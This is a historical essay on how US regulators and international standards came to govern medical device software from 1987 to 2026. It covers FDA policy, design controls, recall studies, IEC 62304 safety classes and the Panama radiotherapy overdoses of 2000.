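The FDA issued a draft policy on computer products in September 1987, two months after AECL finished its corrective plan for the Therac-25. The agency did not start enforcing rules on how manufacturers design devices and their software until June 1998.

### Guidance on software, 1987 to 1991

In 1989 the FDA issued a general statement, which became known as the Draft Software Policy, on how it planned to decide whether a computer product was a medical device and, if so, how to regulate it. The agency never turned this policy into a rule. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) explains that after 1989 such products multiplied and became more varied and complex. According to *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop*, a history by the law firm Mintz, the FDA tried a few times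 to write comprehensive rules for device software but never released a proposed framework.

Other documents dealt with devices with built-in computers. In July 1987 the FDA wrote its field investigators a technical reference on software development. In September 1988 it drafted guidance for staff reviewing 510(k) submissions for computer-controlled devices, and it issued a version in August 1991. In the spring of 1991 it also released a draft guideline on good manufacturing practice for computerised devices, including CT and MRI scanners (Diagnostic Imaging, *FDA issues software guidance*, 1991).

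Guidance, unlike a regulation, does not bind manufacturers. The reviewer guidance probably had the most influence, because a manufacturer that left out what reviewers looked for risked a delay in clearance. But reviewers saw only the documents a company sent them. The FDA was still calling the 1991 version a draft when it announced a replacement in December 1996, in its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996).

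The FDA's binding rule on good manufacturing practice, in force since December 1978, covered how companies made, packed, stored and installed devices, but largely left out how they designed them. A company could therefore follow the rule fully and still produce devices with a dangerous design.

### The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990

On 6 November 1989 Eleanor Chelimsky of GAO gave Congress two sets of testimony about the FDA's device programme. In the first, she said that the FDA's reviews of devices before sale remained inadequate. In the second, about the 1984 rule on adverse event reports, she said that the FDA's systems could not handle the number and variety of reports it received, and that the rule had not given the agency the early warning it expected.

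GAO's auditors reported in 1989 that many manufacturers did not know about the rule and that the FDA had learned of about half of the most serious recalls from sources other than manufacturers' reports.

Even when a company kept good records of complaints, the FDA might not hear about them. The manufacturer of a home apnea monitor, which sounds an alarm if a sleeper stops breathing, received at least 70 complaints between 1983 and 1989 linking the monitor to a patient's death. A complaint does not prove that the monitor caused the death. According to GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor*, the company recorded the complaints but did not fully comply with the reporting rule. The FDA formally inspected the company eight times between 1984 and 1989, yet it did not identify the underreporting until four years after the rule took effect.

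Recalls were also becoming more common. GAO counted 1,635 from 1983 to 1988, including 48 of the most serious kind. There were no more than 200 a year before 1985, and about 300 or more a year after that year. The reporting rule and the growing complexity of devices might both have contributed, but GAO described these explanations as speculative.

The Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valve brought these weaknesses to public attention. It controlled blood flow with a small disc held between two metal struts. One strut could break and release the disc, which was often fatal. The FDA granted the valve premarket approval in 1979, and its manufacturer, a subsidiary of Pfizer, stopped selling it in 1986. In February 1990 a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing on how the company and the FDA had dealt with the fractures. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a later review of how the FDA evaluates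 devices, lists the valve with the Dalkon Shield among the serious safety problems in the history of devices.

The valve contained no software, and it had gone through the strictest review the law provided. Its failures therefore strengthened the case for controlling how companies design devices and for following patients after a device is on sale, but revealed little about the weaknesses of 510(k) clearance.

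The Safe Medical Devices Act became law on 28 November 1990. It let the FDA order recalls, seek civil penalties and require manufacturers to keep studying certain permanent implants after sale. *An Overview of Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Legislation* notes that the Act also defined "substantially equivalent". The FDA no longer had to write a performance standard for every type of Class II device, because the Act let it use other "special controls", such as guidance.

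The Act extended the duty to report to hospitals, nursing homes and distributors, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*. Hospitals had to tell the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths, and the manufacturer about serious injuries. But as of January 1994 the FDA had not published its final regulation on this reporting. GAO's *Safe Medical Devices* (1994) found that many hospitals and other users did not know about their new duty, although the FDA had handed out information at health care conferences. Five years earlier GAO had found the same problem among manufacturers.

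### The evidence from recalls

Another provision of the 1990 Act gave the FDA explicit authority to add design controls to its manufacturing rule. Design controls legally require manufacturers to plan, review, verify, validate and document a device's design before producing it. The FDA used this authority in the Quality System Regulation of October 1996 and explained its reasons in the preamble to *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP); Final Rule* (1996).

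The main evidence was an FDA study, published in January 1990, of the quality problems that led manufacturers to recall devices voluntarily between October 1983 and September 1989. FDA staff attributed about 44 percent of these problems to design errors that adequate design controls might have prevented. The faulty products ranged from pacemakers and ventilators to patient chair lifts. The House committee that reported the 1990 Act similarly noted that almost half of all recalls over five years involved a problem with product design.

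The share was higher for software. A second FDA study, dated May 1992, covered software-related recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991 and attributed over 90 percent of the failures to design errors, which generally occurred because the manufacturer had not validated the software before routine production.

Software does not wear out, and a factory can copy it almost perfectly, so nearly every software fault has to come from its design. The figure the FDA called "even more striking" is therefore what one should expect. It is good evidence that a rule covering only manufacture could do very little about software, but it does not show that software was more dangerous than other parts of a device.

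The 44 percent figure is also less certain than it looks. In its economic analysis for the same regulation, the FDA used recalls from 1988 to 1991 and attributed 30 percent of them to inadequate design controls. That was still about 107 recalls a year, and the old rule did little to prevent them.

### Design controls and the Therac-25's counter

Design controls cover every Class II and Class III device and a short list of Class I devices, including any that software automates. The FDA explained that even thorough testing could not guarantee a proper design for some devices, especially those with extensive software.

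The regulation requires the manufacturer to write and follow procedures for each of nine elements, but it does not prescribe how engineers should design the device. Among these elements, verification checks the design against its written requirements, and validation checks that the finished device meets its users' needs.

The Therac-25 was a Class II device, so these controls would apply to a similar machine designed today. The table applies them to the fault behind the second Yakima overdose, in which a one-byte counter returned to zero and the software skipped its check of the turntable.

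| Element | What the manufacturer must do | Could it have caught the counter fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Describe the design work, define who is responsible for it, and update the plan as the design evolves. | Only indirectly, by making AECL decide who would check its one programmer's work. |
| Input | Write down and approve the requirements, including those for safety, and resolve any that conflict. | It would have helped. "No beam unless the turntable is in position" is a requirement that someone can test. |
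| Output | Document the design so that others can check it against the requirements, and identify the parts essential to its working properly. | It would have helped, by marking the turntable check as essential. |
| Review | Hold formal reviews at suitable stages, with at least one person who is not directly responsible for the stage under review. | Quite likely. A second programmer might have asked what happened after 255. |
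| Verification | Confirm that the output meets the input, and record the method and result. | Very likely, if someone had tested the routine through 256 passes. |
| Validation | Test production units in real or simulated use. Validate the software and analyse risks where appropriate. | Testing in use would probably have missed it. Risk analysis could have made it harmless. |
| Transfer | Translate the design correctly into production specifications. | No. Each machine contained a correct copy of a faulty program. |
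| Changes | Review, approve and validate (or sometimes verify) each change before making it. | Possibly. AECL changed the turntable software after the Hamilton accident, and someone reviewing the change might have noticed the counter. |
| History file | Keep the records that show the design followed the plan and the regulation. | No, but the FDA could have asked to see it in 1986, when AECL had no single test plan. |

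One reason to verify the routine separately is that tests of the whole machine can easily miss the fault. Suppose a tester puts the turntable in the wrong position and gives the "set" command at random moments, so that on average one command in 256 coincides with a zero. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (255/256)^*n*. That is about 32 percent after 100 attempts, and it takes about 765 attempts to reach 95 percent. A programmer testing the routine alone could quickly step through all 256 values.

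Risk analysis offers a different kind of protection. The FDA expected manufacturers to identify a design's hazards both in normal use and when something had failed, including hazards from user error. It also expected them to estimate each risk and reduce any unacceptable one, for example by redesigning the device or adding a warning. (The 1993 proposal used the term "hazard analysis".) An engineer who asked what would happen if the turntable check failed for any reason could have concluded, without finding the counter, that the machine needed an independent interlock.

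AECL's 1983 fault tree used a method the FDA later recommended, but it left out software errors. Under the 1996 regulation, a company could still follow its own procedure and reach a bad conclusion. The law barred the FDA from using design controls to judge whether a device was safe or effective, so its inspectors assessed the company's methods and procedures instead. Inspectors who came to believe that a device already on sale was unsafe had to report it to the FDA's device centre.

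Design controls would have made it much harder for AECL to sell the machine without a test plan, but they would have done less to stop the company from trusting its software too much.

### The faults behind 383 software recalls

Later evidence suggests that fairly ordinary checks could have caught many of the software faults in devices. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, examined 383 software-related recalls from 1983 to 1997. The short descriptions of problems and causes in the FDA's recall data gave enough detail to classify the fault in 342 cases.

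Logic errors accounted for 43 percent of the faults and calculation errors for 24 percent. In one logic error, a patient monitor failed to sound its alarm if a cartridge in its second slot had detected a false signal. In another 6 percent of cases, the manufacturer had changed the software without working out what else the change would affect. Data-handling errors made up 5 percent. The rest fell into nine smaller groups, including faulty requirements at 4 percent and timing errors at 3 percent.

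For 109 of the recalls, Wallace and Kuhn could also identify what triggered the fault. All but three of those faults needed only one condition or a combination of two. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The most complicated fault, in a pump, needed four conditions, one of which was that 31 days had passed.

This matters because nobody can test every combination of settings. A device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each has 10^20 combinations. But a single test covers many pairs of settings at once, and Wallace and Kuhn pointed to a method that covers every pair in 180 tests.

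The study has some serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledged:

- None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury, so the sample leaves out accidents like the Therac-25's.
- Many manufacturers gave no cause, or wrote only "software error". The 109 detailed descriptions may overrepresent faults that were easy to understand.
- "Logic" was partly a default category. With better information, some of those faults might have turned out to be mistakes in the requirements.
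- The records did not show which quality practices the companies had used, so the study cannot show that companies using better ones had fewer recalls.

Testing pairs of settings would not have been enough to find the Tyler fault either, because the fault depended on the operator making a correction within eight seconds.

### Why enforcement waited until June 1998

In June 1990, five months before the Act passed, the FDA announced that it intended to revise its manufacturing rule. It published a proposal on 23 November 1993, and about 280 people and organisations commented. It then circulated a working draft in July 1995, received about 175 more comments, and issued the final regulation on 7 October 1996.

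The FDA spent some of this time matching the regulation to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality systems. In March 1994 it compared its proposal with the European requirements at a meeting in Brussels, which officials from Canada and Japan and industry representatives from several regions also attended. Most exporting manufacturers wanted to run a single quality system for all their markets.

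The 1993 proposal would have put the new requirements into effect 180 days after the final rule. Many manufacturers asked for 18 months because design controls were a major addition. Some also wanted the requirements to take effect in June 1998, when a European directive on medical devices would become mandatory.

Other manufacturers objected to design controls altogether. They expected that the paperwork would restrict creativity and that inspectors with no training in design would second-guess their engineers. Small companies often had no one who could act as an independent reviewer, and they feared having to hire outside engineers. In this industry, 62 percent of establishments had fewer than 20 employees. In its final rule, the FDA clarified that the reviewer could be an employee working on another part of the same device.

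The FDA gave manufacturers most of what they wanted on timing. Those who had asked for 18 months got almost 20, because enforcement of design controls was not due to begin until 1 June 1998. The regulation took effect on 1 June 1997, but for the first year the agency would take no action over design controls against companies making reasonable efforts to comply. Inspectors examined the companies' design procedures and wrote their observations in a separate report, which could not lead to a warning letter. The FDA enforced the rest of the regulation at once and could still act against dangerous devices under its other powers.

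The FDA delayed enforcement of design controls by one year, as it had announced in advance. It had a reasonable case for the delay, since inspectors also had to learn the new requirements. The agency did not announce its draft guidance on validating software, *General Principles of Software Validation* (1997), until 25 July 1997, nearly eight weeks after the regulation took effect.

The FDA expected full compliance with design controls to prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries a year. It estimated that complying with the whole regulation would cost the industry $81.9 million a year, 70 percent of it for design controls. At $5 million per life, the deaths avoided were worth $180 million to $220 million a year.

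The FDA's contractor estimated that design controls would prevent about 43 deaths a year, based on several assumptions. It began with 164 deaths reported in 1991 that it attributed to device failures. It assumed that design caused 30 percent of these, because 30 percent of recalls were due to design, and added 20 percent for unreported deaths. A panel of engineers and regulatory specialists then looked at 100 design-related recalls, and their judgements implied that design controls would have prevented about 73 percent of them. Multiplying 164 by 0.30, 1.2 and 0.73 gives the estimate of 43.

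The allowance for unreported deaths looks low. GAO had estimated that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA in 1984. Deaths are probably more likely to be reported than minor faults, and the law had changed by 1991, but a 20 percent correction still seems too small. But even without a transition year, some companies would not have complied on the first day, so the transition year probably led to fewer deaths than the annual estimate implies.

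Kim Trautman, who had worked on the revision at the FDA for more than three years, did not know how well prepared companies were. She told Halasey (1997), in *Quality Systems on the Fast Track Toward Implementation*, that companies were now asking the agency to be more prescriptive, after urging it for three years not to be, and that few of them had read the preamble. Some start-ups seemed "mesmerized and awestruck" to her, and she thought the companies that sent people to conferences were probably better prepared than those she never heard from.

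Enforcement would also depend on inspections. The FDA had inspected manufacturers less often than the law required, according to GAO's *Medical Technology* (1992), and its inspectors lacked training and often missed problems that emerged later.

### Did the Therac-25 cause these rules?

The Therac-25 accidents, often said to have led to the regulation of medical software, very plausibly influenced the FDA's guidance, but concern about device software predated them. GAO had warned the FDA about it in 1981, and the agency's own task force had expected the risk to grow. From the accidents, the agency's staff learned how little they could tell about a program from a manufacturer's assurances. The timing also gives some support to the accidents' influence. The FDA issued its draft policy on computer products seven months after it asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine,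 and guidance for reviewers followed. Leveson and Turner wrote in 1993 that since the accidents the FDA had moved to improve its reporting system and to include software in its procedures.

The case is much weaker for the 1990 Act and the 1996 regulation. The FDA wrote that it had identified poor design control as a major cause of recalls "since early 1984", more than a year before the first known Therac-25 overdose. Its argument for design controls relied on recall statistics and did not mention the Therac-25. The Therac-25 recall fell within the period of the FDA's 1990 study, so it may well have contributed to the 44 percent, but only as one case among hundreds. The hearing that preceded the Act was about a heart valve. The FDA also wanted its requirements to match those of other countries.

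Software was a small part of the problem that the FDA set out to solve. Wallace and Kuhn reported that only 165 of the 2,792 quality problems that led to recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, or 6 percent, involved software. The FDA would very probably have written design controls even if the Therac-25 had never hurt anyone, because the other 2,627 problems would have remained. The preamble doesn't rule out some influence from the Therac-25 accidents, since an agency can cite statistics in public and still have a particular disaster in mind.

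## How software safety practice reached manufacturers, 1996 to 2026

AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25. By then the US Air Force had been requiring missile contractors to analyse the hazards of their software for about six years. Device manufacturers faced a comparable requirement in 1996. Thirty years later, the requirements are fairly easy to describe, but it is much harder to tell how far engineers have changed the way they work.

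### From missiles to medical devices

In July 1969 a US Defense Department standard, MIL-STD-882, made a system safety programme mandatory for everything the department bought. According to *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008), the standard first dealt with software in some detail in March 1984. A 1987 notice added more software tasks, and the 1993 edition had contractors analyse hardware and software together.

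The Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization (SAMSO) acted sooner. Its *Methodology for System Safety Analysis*, from about 1977, required a "software hazardous effects analysis" of every program that connected directly to an operational weapon. While designing the software, the contractor had to examine all its routines and assume that the computer could at any time make one "illegal skip", a jump to an instruction it should not have reached. If a skip could send a command at the wrong moment or start a critical routine, the contractor had to change the design where practical and report the hazard to the firm analysing the whole weapon.

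Analysts using this method assumed a failure and worked out its effects, so they did not need to find a programming error or estimate how likely one was. *A guide for performing system safety analysis*, by Brush, Douglass and colleagues, gave NASA's contractors similar advice, apparently in 1974, and covered hardware, software, operations and people in a single analysis.

The Defense Department could write such demands into its contracts because it was the customer. *Software and FDA*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, pointed out that the FDA was in a weaker position. It regulated companies that sold to others, and it had too few staff and too little expertise to examine software in depth. If it had copied the military and told companies which programming language to use, their trade associations would have gone straight to Congress.

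Electronic Design, another trade publication, defends part of the difference between industries on the grounds that airlines can keep flying old aircraft when software problems delay a new one, but patients can die while they wait for a new device. This is a fair point about new treatments, but it hardly applies to the Therac-25, since hospitals could treat the same tumours with accelerators that had ordinary interlocks.

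### What the device documents require

In 1996, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 60601-1-4, a standard for electrical medical equipment with programmable parts. It required manufacturers to follow a planned development process, keep a file that linked each hazard to its safeguard, and check that the safeguard worked.

In October 1996, the FDA's Quality System Regulation added design controls, which required design validation to include "software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate". The wording did not strictly require the risk analysis to cover the software, although the FDA clearly expected it to.

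Under ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management for medical devices, the manufacturer lists the hazards it can foresee, estimates the risk from each, and reduces the risks it cannot accept. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The preferred remedy is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a protective measure such as an interlock, and then a warning to the user. The manufacturer then checks that its safeguards work, judges the remaining risk, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

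Software fits this scheme awkwardly. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a switch will wear out, but a programming error is either there or not, and nobody knows in advance how often users will trigger it.

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explained how the agency applied its quality regulation to software. Validation meant gathering objective evidence that the software's specifications matched users' needs and that the software could meet those specifications consistently. A developer cannot test forever, so the FDA asked for more confidence when the software posed more danger. It expected written requirements and checks at every stage of development, but it let the company choose its techniques. A company that bought ready-made software, such as an operating system, remained responsible for showing that the software suited the device.

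The guidance also asked companies to validate their software changes, and the FDA had good evidence for this. Software failures accounted for 242 of the 3,140 device recalls it had analysed from 1992 to 1998. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the fault while changing software that was already in use. The FDA added that none of its advice was new, since many parts of the software industry had worked this way for well over 20 years.

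IEC 62304, which the IEC published on 9 May 2006, turned such principles into a list of tasks from planning to maintenance. It applies to software inside a device and to software that is itself a device. It does not cover validation or final release of the finished product (IEC, 2006).

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes which software documents a company should send when it applies to sell a device. The FDA wants "Enhanced" documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and "Basic" documentation otherwise. The company has to judge this as if the device had no safeguards, and consider foreseeable misuse and poor cybersecurity.

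Since 2 February 2026, the quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international standard on quality management for devices, which gives the standard's text the force of law in the United States. The 1996 regulation dealt with risk explicitly under design validation. ISO 13485 also covers risk in planning, design, purchasing, production and complaint handling. In its final rule, the FDA (2024) called this a more explicit version of what it had always expected. The agency declined to incorporate ISO 14971 and did not incorporate IEC 62304, so manufacturers may still use other methods if they can defend them.

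| Document | First issued | Version in use in December 2026 | Binding in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-4 | 1996 | None. The IEC moved its content into the general standard IEC 60601-1 in 2005. | No |
| ISO 14971 | 2000, after a 1998 standard on risk analysis alone | Third edition, 2019 | No |
| *General Principles of Software Validation* | Draft in 1997 | 2002, for software in devices | No |
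| IEC 62304 | 2006 | 2006 text with a 2015 amendment | No |
| FDA guidance on software in submissions | 1991, for reviewers | 2023 | No |
| FDA quality regulation | 1978, with design controls from 1996 | 2026 | Yes |

### An infusion pump under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes. Class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury.

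An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse enters. On one real pump, the software misread key presses and took 20 millilitres as 200, an example that the computer scientist Kevin Fu gave in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (2011). A manufacturer could classify the software of a similar pump as follows:

1. Name the hazardous situation. The pump gives ten times the intended amount of a strong painkiller.
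2. Assume that the software fails. For this purpose the standard sets the probability of failure at 1.
3. Look for safeguards outside the software. Suppose that this pump has none that would stop the drug in time.
4. Judge the worst harm that could follow. The overdose could kill the patient, so the software belongs in class C.

The second step reverses AECL's approach of leaving programming errors out. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical software, notes that manufacturers tend to overlook the purpose of the new assumption, which is only to help them choose a class. It does not mean the software will fail every time.

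The class determines how much work follows.

| Stage | Class C, for the pump's dosing software | Class A, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Write a plan and keep it current, including the methods and tools to use. | A shorter plan |
| Requirements | State what the software must do, including every safeguard it provides. | Required, but without the safeguards |
| Architecture | Divide the software into parts and show how the design keeps critical parts separate. | Not required |
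| Detailed design | Design each unit and its connections closely enough for a programmer to write it correctly. | Not required |
| Coding and unit checks | Write each unit, set criteria for accepting it, and check it against them. | Write the code |
| Integration | Combine the units and test them together. | Not required |
| System testing | Test the complete software against its requirements. | Required |
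| Risk management | Work out how each part could contribute to a hazard, add safeguards and verify them. | Check whether later changes create new hazards |
| Release and maintenance | Record known faults, control changes, and investigate problems after release. | Required in a lighter form |

For class C software, the acceptance criteria for a unit cover memory overflows and values at the limits of their range, where relevant. The Therac-25's one-byte counter had this kind of fault.

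The manufacturer can lower the class by adding hardware. If a separate mechanism limited the flow enough that no software failure could create an unacceptable risk, the same program could move to class A. The part of the software that only stores the infusion history could also be in class A if it cannot interfere with dosing. IEC 62304 therefore gives companies a reason to include the kind of independent safeguards that AECL removed. The FDA would still ask for Enhanced documentation of the pump, because it judges the danger as it would be without safeguards.

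Until 2015, a hardware safeguard could lower software's safety class by only one step. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* says that year's amendment was partly meant to stop manufacturers from always ending up in class C, but does not settle whether it worked.

### Did engineers change how they work?

In 1993, Leveson and Turner quoted a warning from one FDA official, Frank Houston, that much life-critical software came from small firms, especially in the device industry. His impression was that these firms fitted the profile of those "resistant to or uninformed of the principles" of system safety or software engineering.

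The documents that companies produced did change. In MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track*, Dennis Rubenacker, a device software consultant, said that a submission with software "might have skated through" a decade earlier. Now the FDA wanted written proof that the company had done a hazard analysis, reviewed its requirements, and verified and validated the software.

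Engineering practice may have changed less. Fu reviewed the research for the Institute of Medicine in 2011 and concluded that problems in device software came largely from a failure to apply well-known techniques. A 2009 federal report that Fu quotes compared device software with aircraft software and found an "almost complete lack of regard" for specifying requirements. A useful requirement describes a safe result, such as "stop delivery if dose exceeds patient's prescription", because a pump that only has to meet the requirement "pressing start button begins primary infusion" could still kill a patient.

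This evidence is expert opinion rather than a representative survey of developers, so it can't show how common good or bad practice was. It also dates from only a few years after IEC 62304, when many devices on sale were older than the standard.

Recall counts are difficult to interpret. In *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) searched the FDA's recall records from 2006 to 2011 for words that suggested a computer problem, then read the matching records. They found 1,210 computer-related recalls, 778 of which involved software. Earlier studies report lower shares for software.

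| Years | Share of recalls due to software | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 to 1991 | 6 percent | Wallace and Kuhn |
| 1992 to 1998 | 7.7 percent | FDA |
| 1999 to 2005 | 11.3 percent | Fu, from an earlier study |
| 2006 to 2011 | 14.7 percent | Alemzadeh and colleagues |

Fu dates the 6 percent figure to 1983–1997, the full span of Wallace and Kuhn's study, but the count behind it ended in 1991. The researchers did not all count the same way, so the table shows only a rough trend. In the last period, yearly computer-related recalls rose from 153 in 2006 to 319 in 2011, but most of the increase came in the final year. The 190 in 2010 were a smaller share of all recalls (19 percent) than the 153 in 2006 (22 percent).

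Software recalls can increase even while engineering improves. The number of recalls is roughly the product of three quantities: how many devices contain software, how likely each is to have a serious fault, and how likely it is that someone finds the fault and the company recalls the device. Worse engineering raises the second quantity, but the first and third can grow for other reasons.

The share of devices that involve software certainly grew, and by 2006 it was more than half of those on the US market, according to a figure that Fu cites. If the share had been one fifth in the 1980s, the increase would have multiplied software recalls by about 2.5 even if software quality had not changed, which is close to the rise from 6 to 14.7 percent in the table. The starting figure of one fifth is only an illustration, but it shows that the recall data are compatible with better engineering, worse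 engineering or no change.

Detection probably improved too, because hospitals had to report serious injuries and manufacturers had to keep better records. Software also became easy to correct. Manufacturers dealt with 80 percent of the software recalls in the 2006 to 2011 study by issuing a new version or a patch, and a company may be more willing to announce a recall when the fix is that easy.

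Injury reports can't settle the question either. Fu found only 372 adverse event reports that cited software problems, in a period when more than 500 recalls cited them. A single recall can cover thousands of devices, so reliable reporting would probably produce far more reports than recalls.

The descriptions in the recall records may be more informative than the number of recalls. Alemzadeh and colleagues classified 197 computer-related recalls as safety-critical. They concluded from examples among these that manufacturers had designed many of the devices without identifying and handling the hazard, or had fitted safeguards that did not work properly. In one case, an X-ray table could start moving uncontrollably, and cutting the power did not stop it because the machine switched to its backup battery. The manufacturer should have found this problem by considering how to stop a runaway table.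 The researchers had only short descriptions, mostly from the manufacturers, but examples like this suggest that some companies were still doing poor hazard analysis a decade after the FDA required it.

The methods themselves may be part of the problem. Alemzadeh and colleagues argue that fault trees and similar techniques concentrate on the failure of single components, so they can miss accidents that arise from complex software, human error or interactions between parts. Fu gives the example of a CT scanner and another company's display software, which together sometimes showed doctors a mirror image of the patient. In a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, analysts start from the commands a system can give and ask when each would be dangerous. For the pump, they would ask what happens if the stop command comes late or never comes, whatever the reason.

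### For and against relying on standards

Standards suit an industry whose products are as varied as pacemakers and phone apps, because they can set goals and leave the methods open. They are also international, which matters to companies that export. The FDA estimated that adopting ISO 13485 would save the industry a net $532 million a year, because manufacturers would no longer have to maintain two very similar systems. The people who write standards have often built devices themselves, and FDA staff take part in the committee responsible for ISO 13485. In its 2023 guidance, the agency credited software standards with making development and documentation better and more consistent.

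The main objection is that standards are slow. The IEC's first attempt at a second edition of IEC 62304 was withdrawn around the start of 2022. A later draft drew almost 1,500 comments. It would replace the three safety classes with two levels, as NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains. A committee member said in slides hosted by the software company Qualio that about 20 of the committee's 71 experts were actively working on the revision. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected another draft, with publication perhaps as late as 2029. By then manufacturers would have been using the first edition, published in 2006, for 23 years.

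Putting a standard into law adds a further delay. ISO 13485:2016 became binding in the United States ten years after it appeared. The FDA adopted only that edition, so it will have to amend the regulation again to require a newer edition.

Manufacturers also help write the standards they must follow. The 2015 change to the safety classes reduced their work, but it rewarded them for adding hardware safeguards, so it is weak evidence that the committee served manufacturers at patients' expense.

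Compliance that exists only on paper seems the more serious problem. The Johner Institute reports that even some large corporations write their software requirements twice, once for the auditors and once for the developers. It blames a confusing chapter in IEC 62304, which it says leads companies to write requirements that satisfy the standard but are useless to programmers. The FDA warned in 2023 that design records written long after the work could raise doubts about whether a company controlled its design process. Neither source shows how common these practices are.

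Fu would rather have regulators specify results than technologies. Fu's example is the advice to keep software up to date, which makes sense for a desktop computer, but a failed update could leave a defibrillator useless in an emergency. Under Fu's approach, a company would state what its device must achieve to be safe and then prove that the device achieves it. Fu acknowledges that this proof is only as meaningful as the claims the company chooses. After the Hamilton accident, for example, AECL made a very precise claim about its turntable switches, but the switches had probably not caused the overdose. Fu also recommends that experts independent of the manufacturer review the software.

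## Repeated accidents and late enforcement, 2000 to 2026

In August 2000, physicists at Panama's National Oncology Institute worked around a limit in their treatment-planning software. By then, US manufacturers had been required for more than 15 years to report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA had been enforcing design controls for two years. Both rules applied to the American company that sold the software, but neither prevented 28 patients from receiving too much radiation.

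### A fifth shielding block

The institute treated cancer with gamma rays from a cobalt source, and its staff put metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. A physicist traced the outline of each block on a tablet, and software from Multidata Systems International, a small firm in St. Louis, calculated how long the beam should stay on. When staff also used the software to map the dose inside the body, it accepted at most four blocks, but one of the doctors wanted to use five.

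The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team to investigate at Panama's request. According to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the physicists found they could enter several blocks as if they were one. They traced one loop along the inner edges of the blocks and another along the outer edges. The software accepted this and displayed the blocks correctly on the screen.

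If both loops ran in the same direction, however, the software calculated about half the true dose rate at a depth of 10 centimetres. Treatment time is the prescribed dose divided by the dose rate, so this error doubled the time. If the loops ran in opposite directions, the time was essentially correct. The investigators could reproduce the error with a single small block in one corner, which showed that the number of blocks was not the cause. One overexposed patient had received about 1.3 minutes of radiation from each direction, while most other patients they checked had received between 0.5 and 0.8.

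In November 2000 the doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they checked how staff had copied the computer's numbers, not whether the numbers were right. In February 2001 outside auditors tested the system and measured doses within 2.1 percent of those prescribed. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering blocks, and the institute had no written procedure that would have revealed it. The physicists found the error in March. When the IAEA's team arrived in late May, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. In *Can Software Kill?*, McCormick (2004) counted 21 deaths by March 2004, though some of those patients would have died of cancer anyway.

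Multidata instructed users in its manual to verify every result independently, and a hand calculation would have immediately revealed a doubled treatment time. The company's business manager, Mick Conley, told McCormick that the software had calculated the correct dose for the data it received. Panamanian prosecutors charged three physicists with second-degree murder. But the manual did not explain how to trace the blocks, and the software gave no warning when someone traced them in a way Multidata had not intended. The hospital's failure to check the results seems more immediate, but it does not excuse the software, because Multidata should have expected some users to need more than the four blocks it allowed.

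The FDA moved quickly at first. The IAEA told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the accident on 21 May 2001, according to the commission's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001), and FDA inspectors were at Multidata by 31 May. The company started a recall in September but took until early 2003 to finish it. The FDA did not legally restrict the company until 7 May 2003, when it announced a court order barring Multidata from making or selling radiation therapy devices until it had corrected its problems.

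The FDA had known for a decade that Multidata was a poor manufacturer. Its inspectors had visited several times since April 1993 and had documented "extensive and persistent deficiencies" every time, according to the agency's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health 2003* (2003). Those findings concerned the company's general practices, so they gave no warning about the shielding blocks. The hospital had also installed its system in 1993, and the FDA did not apply design controls retroactively to finished designs. But the older rule on good manufacturing practice had applied throughout and covered many of the violations inspectors kept finding.

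### From inspection finding to ordered recall

The FDA has several ways to respond to a manufacturer that breaks its rules, and usually starts with the mildest.

| Step | What happens | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection finding | Investigators visit the factory and give the company a list of problems. | Nothing by itself. The company usually promises corrections. |
| Warning letter | The FDA sets out the violations and threatens further action. | Nothing directly, although other federal agencies may consider the letter when awarding contracts. |
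| Seizure | A court lets the government take faulty goods, often from a factory or warehouse. | The company loses those goods. Devices in hospitals stay where they are. |
| Consent decree | The company agrees to terms, and a judge makes them a court order. | The company must meet the terms, which may include halting production. |
| Ordered recall | The FDA invokes a decree or its power under the 1990 Act. | The company must remove or correct devices already in use. |

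The FDA can change the order of these steps or skip some. *FDA Targets Device GMPs in Consent Decree* (Dickinson, 2003) recounts that Multidata received a warning letter in July 1998, five years after the first bad inspection and five years before the decree. The decree required the company to hire an outside expert to evaluate the code of all its software. If Multidata broke the terms, the FDA could order a recall or any other correction it thought necessary.

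Someone has to check that a company complies with a decree. In October 2016 the FDA urged clinics to stop using Multidata's devices after finding that the company was violating its decree and that at least two of its products on the US market had never gone through 510(k) review.

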